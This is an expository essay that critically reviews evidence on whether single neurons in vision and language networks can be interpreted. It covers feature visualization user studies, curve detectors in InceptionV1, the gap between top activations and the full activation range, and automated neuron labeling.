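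The study had 323 participants recruited online, and each saw only one kind of reference image. Participants answered 67% of questions correctly with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. They did about as well with photographs as with synthetic images, even when everything in the photographs except the most important patch was blurred. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. The two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so participants' carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores.

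| Test | Synthetic images | Photographs | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Second experiment, same presentation | 72% | 91% | not reported |
| Second experiment, one strongly exciting image only | 64% | 73% | not reported |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

The covered squares make the test demanding. They also make it crude, because a square of fixed size may hide only part of what excites the neuron, or several things at once. People did well on one neuron that apparently responds to yellow and black, but scored at or just above chance on most. The experiment does not support the idea that visualizations isolate causes better than photographs do, at least for people who look at them for a few seconds.

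### Different paths through the network

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if a visualization explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons throughout the network as a photograph of a cat does. They tested this on the final class scores because the correct meaning of each of those units is known in advance. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and measured how well the activations from each visualization correlated at every layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

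Through the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, so a visualization of a cat was about as similar to photographs of pizza as to photographs of cats. The scores rose only in the last third. Other unfamiliar images did not generally score this low. In all but the last few layers, photographs from two other collections, one made up of objects outside ImageNet's classes, resembled others of their own class more than the visualizations did.

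Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This goes further than their experiment, which covers class scores, whereas the Circuits articles mostly interpret neurons in the middle of the network. A curve detector in mixed3b has far fewer layers before it, so there are fewer places where the network could process its visualization differently from natural images. Layout may also affect the result. The comparison matches activations position by position, so a pattern repeated all over an image will correlate poorly with one object in the middle of a photograph, even if both excite the same channels. The result is still a good reason to run the test on hidden neurons before trusting their visualizations.

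The paper also shows that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations display almost anything, with little or no effect on how it classifies photographs.

### What the extremes of a function reveal

The theoretical part of *Don't trust your eyes* treats a neuron as a function *f* that turns an image into a number. It examines how well a researcher with a perfect visualization, who knows which images give the highest and lowest values of *f* and what those values are, could predict *f* for a new image.

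Guessing the midpoint between a function's minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule for reading visualizations can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any function, there is another function with the same two extremes for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This remains true even if the researcher knows that the function is a neural network, or that it only rises. Nor can any rule guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the function's value for a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

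Two functions can have the same extremes and still differ in between. Suppose both take a single number as input and equal 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1. One stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then climbs steadily to 1. The other climbs to 1 by input 0.5 and stays there. At 0.5, the first is at its minimum and the second is at its maximum, so someone who knows only the extremes can do no better than guess a value of 0.5.

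The theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces neurons that behave this way. It is consistent with the 82% that participants achieved, since a reader's assumptions may happen to suit a particular neuron, but the reader can't know this in advance. The theorem also applies to explanations based on the photographs that most excite a neuron, with which people scored 92%. So it can't explain why synthetic images do worse, and it is a weak reason to give up a method that works in practice.

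The theory suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, and the researchers made a preliminary check of this on 84 InceptionV1 units. People tended to find units easier to interpret when the gradient turned less sharply in the first steps of gradient ascent (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and human scores). How far the whole ascent path strayed from a straight line showed no relationship to the scores.

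### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can solve the two-photograph task without understanding the neuron. In its example, the least exciting images make it obvious that the neuron doesn't detect corn, so a participant can rule out the photograph of corn without knowing what the neuron does detect. The paper proposes a control that replaces the strongly exciting images with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy would then fall to 50%. The objection has some force against the headline figures of Borowski and colleagues, who also showed participants the least exciting images. When they showed just one strongly exciting image, participants scored only 64% with synthetic images.

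Results also depend on the kind of visualization. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar test with 174 participants that compared images made by the 2017 method with images from a later method, MACO. MACO builds an image from waves, keeps the strength of each wave at a value typical of photographs, and changes only how the waves line up. Both the type of visualization and the network significantly predicted whether participants chose correctly. The units were class outputs from three other networks, so the test did not cover hidden neurons in InceptionV1.

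In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) collect patches of photographs that excite a neuron and build a new image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. They judge that older methods produce repetitive patterns and irrelevant details, especially on modern networks, and report that their own images did better in a user study. But an image built this way can also include things that only happen to appear alongside what the neuron detects. Grass often appears behind birds, so the image for a beak neuron could contain grass. To prevent this, the researchers weight each earlier activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron, which makes the image's reliability depend on that estimate.

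### The defense

Olah and his co-authors never proposed relying on the images alone. *Feature Visualization* says that the method by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they tested their reading of 4a:143 on photographs. Later articles in the series also recommended using visualizations together with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice, and suggest using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

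This answers the criticism that the group took the synthetic images at face value, but it doesn't show that those images add anything to the photographs. In one condition, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants five photographs and four synthetic images, and participants did no better with this mixture than with either kind alone. But they spent only about four to nine seconds on each trial. A researcher who studies a neuron for hours can use a strange detail in a synthetic image to form a new hypothesis and test it, and no experiment described here measures that benefit.

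One can also defend the images as names, since a swatch of fur is easier to remember than "4a:143" and a name can be useful without being a full description. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses visualizations partly in this way, to label the entries of an activation vector. But it also presents those labels as showing what each neuron detects, which a name doesn't have to do. Names can also mislead. If the researchers had stopped at their first image of 4a:143, they would have labeled a fur detector with the top of a dog's head, and anyone who later traced a circuit through that neuron would have started from the wrong idea.

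## Curve detectors: the best-documented single neurons

Neuron 4a:143 shows how easily one picture can mislead. Nick Cammarata and his colleagues used much more than pictures to study ten curve detectors in mixed3b. They expected to need about a week to understand these neurons but spent months. If a single neuron is ever the right thing to explain, these ten should be examples.

Each of the ten curve detectors responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different angle. This narrow definition leaves out neurons that use curves to detect circles, spirals or hourglass shapes, and neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners. That probably explains why the family has only ten members, while *Branch Specialization* counts 30 curve-related neurons in the same layer.

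Olah and colleagues place curve detectors between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubt. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input for a researcher to trace every connection back to it.

### Four claims and seven arguments

Cammarata and his colleagues suspected that people disagreed about such neurons partly because they had different claims in mind. It is fairly easy to show that when a curve detector responds strongly, the image reliably contains a curve. The group also defended four claims that are more open to dispute:

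- Causality: the neurons respond to curves themselves, and not to something that tends to appear with curves.
- Generality: they respond to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and with little regard to color, brightness or texture.
- Purity: they have no meaningful second function. Weak responses to edges and angles don't count against this, because they follow naturally from the way the network detects curves.
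- Family: together, the neurons cover curves at every angle.

The evidence is the seven arguments Olah and colleagues listed in *Zoom In*. Each is relevant mainly to one or two of the claims.

| Argument | What the researchers did | Main claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Made images that strongly excite each neuron | Causality |
| Dataset examples | Examined photographs that excite a neuron to different degrees | Purity |
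| Synthetic examples | Drew curves and angles and measured the responses | Generality |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs and recorded the whole family | Family |
| Feature implementation | Read the weights that lead into the neurons | Causality, purity |
| Feature use | Checked which later neurons take input from them | Purity |
| Handwritten circuits | Set the weights of a new network by hand | Causality |

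None of these methods is specific to curves, and the researchers took several of them from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause the neurons to respond and that each neuron prefers a different angle. They did not fully rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second kind of stimulus. Purity is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because it requires showing that the neurons respond to nothing but curves.

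### What in a photograph excites the neuron

Images generated to excite a curve detector always showed curves, even when the program also rewarded variety among the images. But these images don't explain why a neuron responds to a particular photograph. Many of the photographs that most excite the curve detector 3b:379 show clocks, so it could be mistaken for a clock detector.

To find out which parts of a photograph affected 3b:379, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in mixed3a by the weight connecting the two. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 and a weight of −2 contributes −6. The researchers then dropped the signs and used feature visualization to turn the contributions into an image, which shows whatever pushed 3b:379's response up or down. These images showed the curves in the photographs, including faint ones that Cammarata had missed when he sorted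 more than 800 photographs by hand.

This is better evidence than the clocks alone because the calculation uses the network's own weights. But it isn't a fully independent check, since it relies on feature visualization to display the result. It also treats the pre-activation as a weighted sum of the activations in mixed3a, which is only approximately right because of the squeezed channels in between.

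### Drawn curves and angles

The researchers drew their own curves because nobody has labeled the angles and radii of the curves in photographs. They varied the angle and curvature and measured a neuron's response to each combination. Neuroscientists also draw their own images when they study cells that respond to shapes.

Simple drawings could excite a curve detector up to 24 standard deviations above its average response over the dataset. A standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average, and in any distribution at most one value in 576 can lie at least 24 standard deviations away. The drawings that caused the strongest responses resembled the neuron's visualization in angle and curvature. Like visualizations, these drawings excite the neurons to a degree that photographs rarely match, so the researchers still needed photographs to learn how the neurons usually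 behave.

The researchers plotted the responses by angle and curvature, and the plot formed a triangle. The neuron responds to a tightly curved line over a wide range of rotations because the line turns through many angles, while a nearly straight line turns through very few and has to be at almost exactly the right angle. Color and whether the shape was filled in made little difference, although the neurons respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve have different colors.

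Curve detectors respond to curves of different radii. They also respond weakly to straight edges, which are curves with an infinite radius, within a narrow range of angles. They might therefore respond to any shape with a line in the right direction, whether or not it bends. To test this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight arms meeting at a corner. A neuron responded when either arm lined up with part of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle looked most like that curve.

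They then drew a series of shapes that changed step by step from sharp angles to smooth arcs. The neuron's strongest response rose at each step. This is good evidence that these neurons respond to roundness as well as direction, because a detector of suitably placed lines would have no reason to respond more to the rounder shapes. The researchers couldn't systematically draw every possible shape, so they chose angles as a test case. The drawings therefore support generality much better than purity, since a neuron that also responded to some texture would have passed all of these tests.

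### Rotating a photograph

A tuning curve is a graph of a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. To test the family claim, the researchers rotated photographs that excite a curve detector and plotted the responses of all the neurons in the family on one graph. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred angle. As one neuron stopped responding, the next began. Together the bumps went around the full circle of angles, with some gaps.

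The rotation test supports the claim that the neurons detect the same thing at different angles, but it also makes a single neuron look less adequate as a unit by itself. A moderate response from one curve detector could mean a clean curve at a slightly wrong angle or a flawed curve at the right angle. Later layers can distinguish these cases by comparing the neuron with its neighbors, since a neighbor will respond more in the first case. The family is therefore a better unit than any of its members for determining a curve's angle. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them on the importance of families in 2019.

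### Reading a block of weights

The other arguments come from the network's weights. The curve detectors in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, so a 5×5 block of weights connects each of them to each neuron in mixed3a. Each weight in the block corresponds to one position of the earlier neuron relative to the later one. Neighboring positions are 8 pixels apart in the input image, because the layer's 28 columns span 224 pixels. A positive weight makes the later neuron more active when the earlier one responds at that position, and a negative weight makes it less active.

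Suppose that an early neuron detects small arches, and that the following (invented) weights connect it to a detector of larger arches:

| | Far left | Left | Center | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One up | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Level | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| One down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arch. If a photograph contains a large arch in exactly this position, the early neuron might have an activation of 1 at each of the five positive positions, and the block contributes 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. If the arch is one row lower, three of the activations are multiplied by −1 and two by 0, so the block contributes −3. The later neuron therefore responds to small pieces of curve only when they are arranged along a larger curve.

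The real blocks look much like this. Between an early curve detector and a later one with the same preferred angle, Olah and colleagues found a curve of strong positive weights surrounded by zero or slightly negative weights. They describe the later neuron as detecting a "tangent curve" at each point along its preferred curve. Early detectors for the opposite angle have negative weights all along the curve. If the early detector's angle differs slightly from the later one's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that it matches better. The pattern rotates from one member of the family to the next.

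The earlier layers have the same kind of structure. Early filters that respond to edges at particular angles feed into rough line detectors. These feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, which both feed into the curve detectors of mixed3b.

### What the published weights leave out

The published blocks skip over the squeezed channels of the 5×5 branch and leave out a ReLU, so their weights can exaggerate how strongly one neuron inhibits another. For example, suppose a squeezed channel adds the activation of neuron E, subtracts the activation of neuron F, and feeds into a curve detector with a weight of 2. Multiplying out gives E a weight of 2 and F a weight of −2. If E has an activation of 1 and F has an activation of 3, the contribution calculated from these weights is −4. In the network, the channel's sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the actual contribution is 0.

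According to *Visualizing Weights*, the squeezed channels are often polysemantic because they compress so much information, and it is often more helpful to skip them. Skipping them is a reasonable way to make the circuit readable, but even the tidiest circuit in InceptionV1 still passes through channels that are often harder to interpret than the curve detectors.

A larger gap is that Olah and colleagues didn't understand the role of many smaller weights, though they saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of activation. Mixed3a has 256 neurons, so each curve detector has 256 × 25 = 6,400 weights after multiplying out. A hundred inputs, each with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.05, would together add 5, more than any single weight in the example above. Small weights could therefore combine to produce a weak response to something other than curves.

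The connections to later layers are also consistent with these neurons being curve detectors. They feed into neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which use them as one would expect. If the ten neurons had an important second function, they would probably also have strong connections to neurons unrelated to curves. A minor second function could be hidden among the weaker connections.

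### Building curve detectors by hand

*Curve Circuits* describes how the researchers tested their understanding of how the network detects curves by trying to build curve detectors themselves. They wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In his slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah calls this a "clean room reimplementation", meaning that the researchers worked from their explanation and didn't copy the trained weights.

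Olah describes the general procedure in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. The researchers start with a network whose weights are all zero, then set the weights themselves. The curve circuit has around 50,000 parameters, and Olah thought it was probably the largest circuit they had carefully understood. A short program can produce that many parameters because the neurons come in rotated copies, so a rule that works for one angle works for the others.

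*Curve Circuits* compares the handmade neurons with the originals by measuring their responses to drawn curves. It reports that the handmade neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and angles, but they did not match the originals' ability to cope with different colors and textures. The explanation therefore captures how the network detects the shape of a curve, but not all of the generality that Cammarata and his colleagues claimed for the neurons.

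This is still a demanding test, because a vague account of lines adding up to curves wouldn't specify the number in each cell of a 5×5 block. The test reveals less about purity, since a copy built only to detect curves would match the original on drawn curves even if the original also responded to, say, fur. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers can also replace the part of an existing network they have understood with handmade weights. Measuring how well the patched network classifies photographs would be a better test of purity, since the loss of a hidden function could then cause mistakes.

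### Findings that fit less well

The drawings also showed that curve detectors are fragile. Changes in angle or curvature that a person could barely see shifted a neuron's response by several standard deviations. The researchers found the same problem as early as conv2d1. They suspected that changes to individual pixels would have worse effects, because pixels can vary in far more ways than a curve's angle and radius. Olah and colleagues allow a meaningful feature to be noisy, so fragility doesn't make the neurons meaningless. It does qualify the claim of generality, because a curve detector that tolerates large changes in color can still react sharply to a tiny change in shape.

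The neurons also respond more when short lines run perpendicular to the curve, an effect the researchers call combing. Combing occurs in many other networks, including some trained on photographs of places, and there is weak evidence for it in animals. When another team looked for images that excite a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective was a circle with lines sticking out of it.

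Nobody knows the reason for combing. One possible reason is that important curves often come with such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the markings around the rim of a clock. The lines may increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings, or be a useless side effect of a convenient way to build the detector. Combing may also let curve detectors help detect fur in some contexts, which would weaken the purity claim because the neurons would have a second function.

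Curve detectors in the earlier layers conv2d2 and mixed3a respond to their preferred curves but also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, which the researchers call an echo. The echoes are gone by mixed3b, probably because negative weights from early detectors that face the opposite way cancel them. The case for purity would have been weaker if the detailed study had examined the curve detectors in mixed3a.

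Neuron 4a:406, one layer after mixed3b, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responds in a confusing way at two other angles. Photographs helped explain this by showing that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. Cammarata and his colleagues therefore preferred to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They used it as an example of how subjective it can be to interpret a neuron.

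The case also shows a problem with the idea of purity, which is that a neuron's purity depends partly on how well its interpreter has described it. If 4a:406 is described as detecting "upward-facing curves", it has extra responses that need explaining, but these are part of one function if it is described as detecting "tilted circles". Someone who stopped at the drawings could easily have recorded 4a:406 as a flawed curve detector.

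### Ten neurons out of 10,000

The seven arguments are convincing together because their methods can fail in different ways but all support the same conclusion. A neuron that detected something other than curves would be unlikely to respond to drawn curves, take its input from neurons that detect smaller curves, and feed into circle detectors.

The seven arguments show that the curve neurons are meaningful units, but not that they are more meaningful than the directions between them. For example, adding the activations of two curve detectors with neighboring angles gives a direction in mixed3b that doesn't lie along any single neuron's axis. If the two detectors' responses overlap enough, the sum will respond most to curves between the two angles, and it would probably pass most of the same tests. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve features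 missing from the family of ten.

The whole investigation is also hard to repeat on the rest of the network. Dog heads are harder to draw than curves, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the methods take much more effort for complex features. They suggest using a three-dimensional model to produce dog heads at different angles, and they expect arguments from weights to remain easy to apply. There is some evidence for deeper neurons. Olah reports that when the group removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

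Time is another obstacle. If each family of ten neurons took just one month, 10,000 neurons would take 1,000 months, or more than 80 years. Cammarata and his colleagues anticipated this worry. They replied that they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance and spent the months of work on the details, and that the main function of most families is just as easy to see from visualizations and photographs. This is plausible for curves, where the detailed study confirmed the first impression. But neurons 4a:143 and 4a:406 are both easy to misread at first, so a quick look at thousands of neurons would lead to some confident mistakes.

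In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which have 1,056 channels, then about 850 of the understood neurons are in those layers and about 2,150 are among the other 8,900 or so, roughly a quarter. An unexplained neuron may still be meaningful, since the group may not have reached it yet. But the curve detectors come from the part of the network the group understood best, so their success is weak evidence of how many of the other 7,000 neurons would prove meaningful under the same scrutiny.

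## Top-activating images versus the whole range of activation

People who inspect a neuron quickly usually look only at the few photographs that activate it most, which can be misleading. The photographs that most activate neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 show snow, skis and snowmobiles, so it looks like a snow detector, but dogs and similar animals also activate it at lower levels. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found this second role by dividing the neuron's activations into eight equal intervals between zero and the maximum and working out which classes of photograph filled each interval.

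The top-activating image patches are a poor sample because there are so few of them. Suppose a neuron's positive activations follow an exponential distribution, where each equal increase in activation makes a value rarer by the same factor. If the neuron fires on 110,000 out of a million patches, the nine strongest activations will typically be more than nine times the average positive activation, but they will account for less than a tenth of a percent of the neuron's total output. Anyone who labels the neuron from those nine patches is extrapolating to the other 109,991 that activate it.

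Photographs can at least show the rest of the range, an advantage over synthetic images that *Feature Visualization* noted in 2017.

### The spectrum of 3b:379

Cammarata and his colleagues examined the whole range of activation for the curve detector 3b:379, which fires in only 11% of cases. They included pre-activations because ReLU outputs zero both for a patch that almost excites the neuron and for one that strongly inhibits it. Positive values become roughly exponentially less frequent as they increase.

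The researchers then drew images at random from each part of the range and arranged them in a grid, which they called a quilt.

| Value of 3b:379 before ReLU | What the images tend to show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves much like the one in the neuron's visualization |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves that are too flat, slightly off angle or flawed in some other way |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arc at all, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
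| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle |

The order of the rows is good evidence that the neuron has one main function. A single property, how closely the image matches a curve at the preferred angle, changes steadily down the table. A similar table for neuron 136 would change abruptly from snow to dogs.

### Labeling images blind

People who expect to see curves will probably find some, so Cammarata also sorted images without knowing how strongly each one had excited the neuron. The researchers divided the values of 3b:379 into bins 100 units wide and drew a fixed number of images at random from each bin. He put more than 800 images into four categories:

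- curve: a curve at an angle similar to the one in the neuron's visualization, across most of the image's width;
- imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as a corner that interrupts the arc;
- unrelated: no curve;
- opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred angle.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, and the images that excited the neuron strongly were overwhelmingly curves. But many images that excited it more weakly fell into neither of the first two categories. Cammarata found the faint cases hard to judge because, after looking at hundreds of curves, he began to see afterimages and couldn't always tell whether a subtle curve was really in the picture. He was the only labeler, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with him.

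### Where the curves went

Drawing the same number of images from each bin overrepresents strong activations relative to the dataset. When the researchers weighted each bin by how often its values occur across ImageNet, strong activations became too rare to see on the graph, and most of the images labeled as curves were ones that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. Taken literally, this would mean that the curve detector misses most curves.

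The researchers attribute this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves. As an invented example, suppose that 500 out of 100,000 patches contain a clear curve and the neuron fires strongly on all of them. Another 89,000 patches contain no curve and leave the neuron silent, but the labeler mistakes 2% of these for curves. That makes 1,780 false curves and 500 real ones, so 78% of the labeled curves fall where the neuron is silent, even though it fires on every real one.

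For this reason, the researchers didn't publish a precision-recall curve, a standard graph for judging a detector. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of real curves on which the neuron fires. In the invented example, measured recall would be 22% even though true recall is 100%. They expected the same problem in their own data, because cases without a strong response would dominate the recall figure and most of those cases might be labeling errors.

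That is a good reason to distrust a recall figure, but it doesn't show that the neuron's recall is high. A second person could have checked how many of the supposed curves that didn't activate the neuron were real.

### Weighting by activation

The researchers also questioned whether frequency is the right measure of importance. A density plot consists mostly of cases in which the neuron didn't fire, and these may not matter much for understanding what it does. They therefore weighted each value by its size:

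contribution of activation *a* = *a* × *p*(*a*)

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability density of *a*. The contributions of all the values of *a* add up to the neuron's expected (average) activation, so each kind of image supplies a share of it. Curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of that average for 3b:379.

The effect of the weighting is easy to calculate for an exponential distribution. If the positive activations have mean *m*, then

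share of firings above *t* = e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

share of expected value above *t* = (1 + *t*/*m*) × e<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

Activations above 3*m* make up e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%, of firings but four times that share, or about 20%, of the expected value. Activations below *m* make up 63% of firings but only 26% of the expected value. The weighting therefore gives strong firings more influence, but the most extreme ones don't dominate, since half of the expected value still comes from activations below about 1.7*m*.

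The main argument for this measure is that the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation twice as large has twice the effect on the sum. But pooling directly follows mixed3b and favors the strongest activations, which the researchers mentioned as a reason high activations might matter even more than the formula implies. ReLU in later layers could make small contributions matter either less or more, because a small contribution might disappear in a negative sum or be just enough to lift the sum above zero.

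Oikarinen and Weng measured importance more directly in ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) changed on each of ImageNet's validation photographs. Then they ranked the photographs by how strongly they excited the channel and added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the photograph that excited it most. The table compares their averages over all channels with an exponential distribution, where the top fraction *q* of values contributes *q* × (1 − ln *q*) of the expected value.

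| Strongest inputs | Share of expected value if exponential | Measured share of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 33% | 31% |
| 50% | 85% | 77% |

The two columns are surprisingly close, which gives some support to weighting activations by their size. Part of the agreement may be coincidence, because Oikarinen and Weng averaged each channel's activation over the whole photograph, and such averages needn't be exponential. The share of the impact that comes from the strongest 10% of photographs also varies with depth, from about 12% in the first layer to 39% in the last stage. The weighting is therefore a reasonable estimate for a typical neuron, but nobody has shown that it is right for 3b:379.

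### The other 45%

If curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of the neuron's output, the other two categories supply 45%, which is a lot for a neuron that is supposed to be pure. Cammarata and his colleagues suggest that the images in these two categories are labeling errors or noisy images that make the neuron misfire. As evidence, they cite their attribution images, which show what drove the neuron's response and revealed faint curves in many of the photographs.

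These attribution images are a weaker check than they seem, because the largest weights into 3b:379 come from neurons that detect lines and smaller curves. Even a patch of clutter that happened to activate the neuron would probably produce an image with some curved strokes. In a fairer test, someone would look for curves in attribution images from patches that activated the neuron and patches that didn't, without knowing which were which.

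The makeup of the 45% matters more to the claim of purity than its size. 3b:379 is a noisy but pure curve detector if the 45% is assorted clutter and faint edges, but it has a second function if a large part is fur. The labels can't distinguish these cases, because fur and clutter without a curve both count as "unrelated". Sorting the unrelated images by content would have been a better test. The researchers' conclusion that any second function must be rare therefore depends more on the quilts, the attribution images and the weights than on the 55% figure.

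### The interpretability illusion

Even a study of the whole range covers only the images in one dataset. If ImageNet had no clocks, for example, many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly would show something else. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) described a more serious version of this problem in BERT, a language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron's activation and ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

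The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Each set suggests a clear label, but none of the labels fits the other sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether this was common. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction in activation space, or sentences chosen at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set was random.

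| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns among the top-activating sentences were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

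They suggest three causes. The collections occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences farthest along an axis come from a different region in each collection. Neighboring sentences in that space also tend to resemble one another, so the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly will often share a topic even if the neuron is unrelated to it. Some annotators were also too ready to see patterns. One reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, and another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

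The neurons carried some information that held up across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce if the datasets were independent, but a list of the ten sentences that activate a neuron most strongly is a poor way to find such relationships.

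The result doesn't carry over directly to InceptionV1, because BERT's final layer doesn't set negative values to zero and the researchers left images for future work. The warning also applies less to 3b:379 than to most neurons, because its weights and its responses to drawn curves are evidence that doesn't depend on which photographs ImageNet contains. It applies fully to a neuron known only from the ImageNet photographs that activate it most.

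### Sampling from the whole range

Later researchers adopted parts of the approach to 3b:379. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used the expected-value plot to study directions in a small language model, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens on which this direction is active. That share rises from 25% where the direction is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The strongest examples alone would have made the direction look like an almost perfect detector, though most of its total activation does come from Arabic script.

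Bricken and colleagues also displayed examples from several levels of activation, and researchers who applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 later sampled ten intervals. Sampling from evenly spaced intervals is a compromise between a random sample, in which the neuron would be silent or nearly so for almost every image, and a list of the strongest activations, which shows only one end of the range. It covers every level but greatly overrepresents the rare ones. Suppose a neuron's firings are exponentially distributed with mean *m* and a maximum of 8*m*. If a researcher draws five images from each of eight equal intervals, the top interval provides an eighth of the sample but less than 0.1% of the firings, so the researcher has to weight the intervals before drawing conclusions about the neuron's usual behavior.

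The other change was to score a label by how well it predicts activations. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented labels that GPT-4 wrote for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from the label alone, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real values. Only a little over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or more, and even that score refers to a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page on the method, explains that scoring on random text is difficult because neurons rarely activate.

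Oikarinen and Weng applied this kind of scoring to image classifiers, using 10,000 photographs that they had not selected for high activation. They described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled + …, fitted to its whole range of activation. For ResNet-50, predictions from their best descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. Labels from three older methods, all aimed at the strongest activations, scored between 0.09 and 0.19. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations.

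### Labels outside the top range

People are also less accurate when the test images are less extreme. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the two-photograph task of Borowski and colleagues. For two versions of ResNet-50, they replaced the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it fell almost to chance. With photographs as reference images, it fell further when the test photographs came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

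The researchers considered the harder test fair because each neuron's activations formed one smooth distribution, with no separate peak for the strongest images. They took this as a sign that weak and strong images excite the neuron in the same way. But a neuron that responds to two features with overlapping activation ranges can also produce a smooth distribution, so the strong and weak images may still show different things. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove that neurons respond to a second feature either, since a faint or flawed curve is harder to recognize than a clean one even if the neuron detects only curves.

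The usual way of checking labels would miss this problem. Raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that the score then doesn't depend on how well the label fits all other inputs. The label "animal" could score perfectly for a neuron that detects only dogs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) proposes measuring the correlation between label and activation over all inputs instead. That is a better test, but random inputs seldom include near misses. EleutherAI, a research group, considers randomly chosen counterexamples a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

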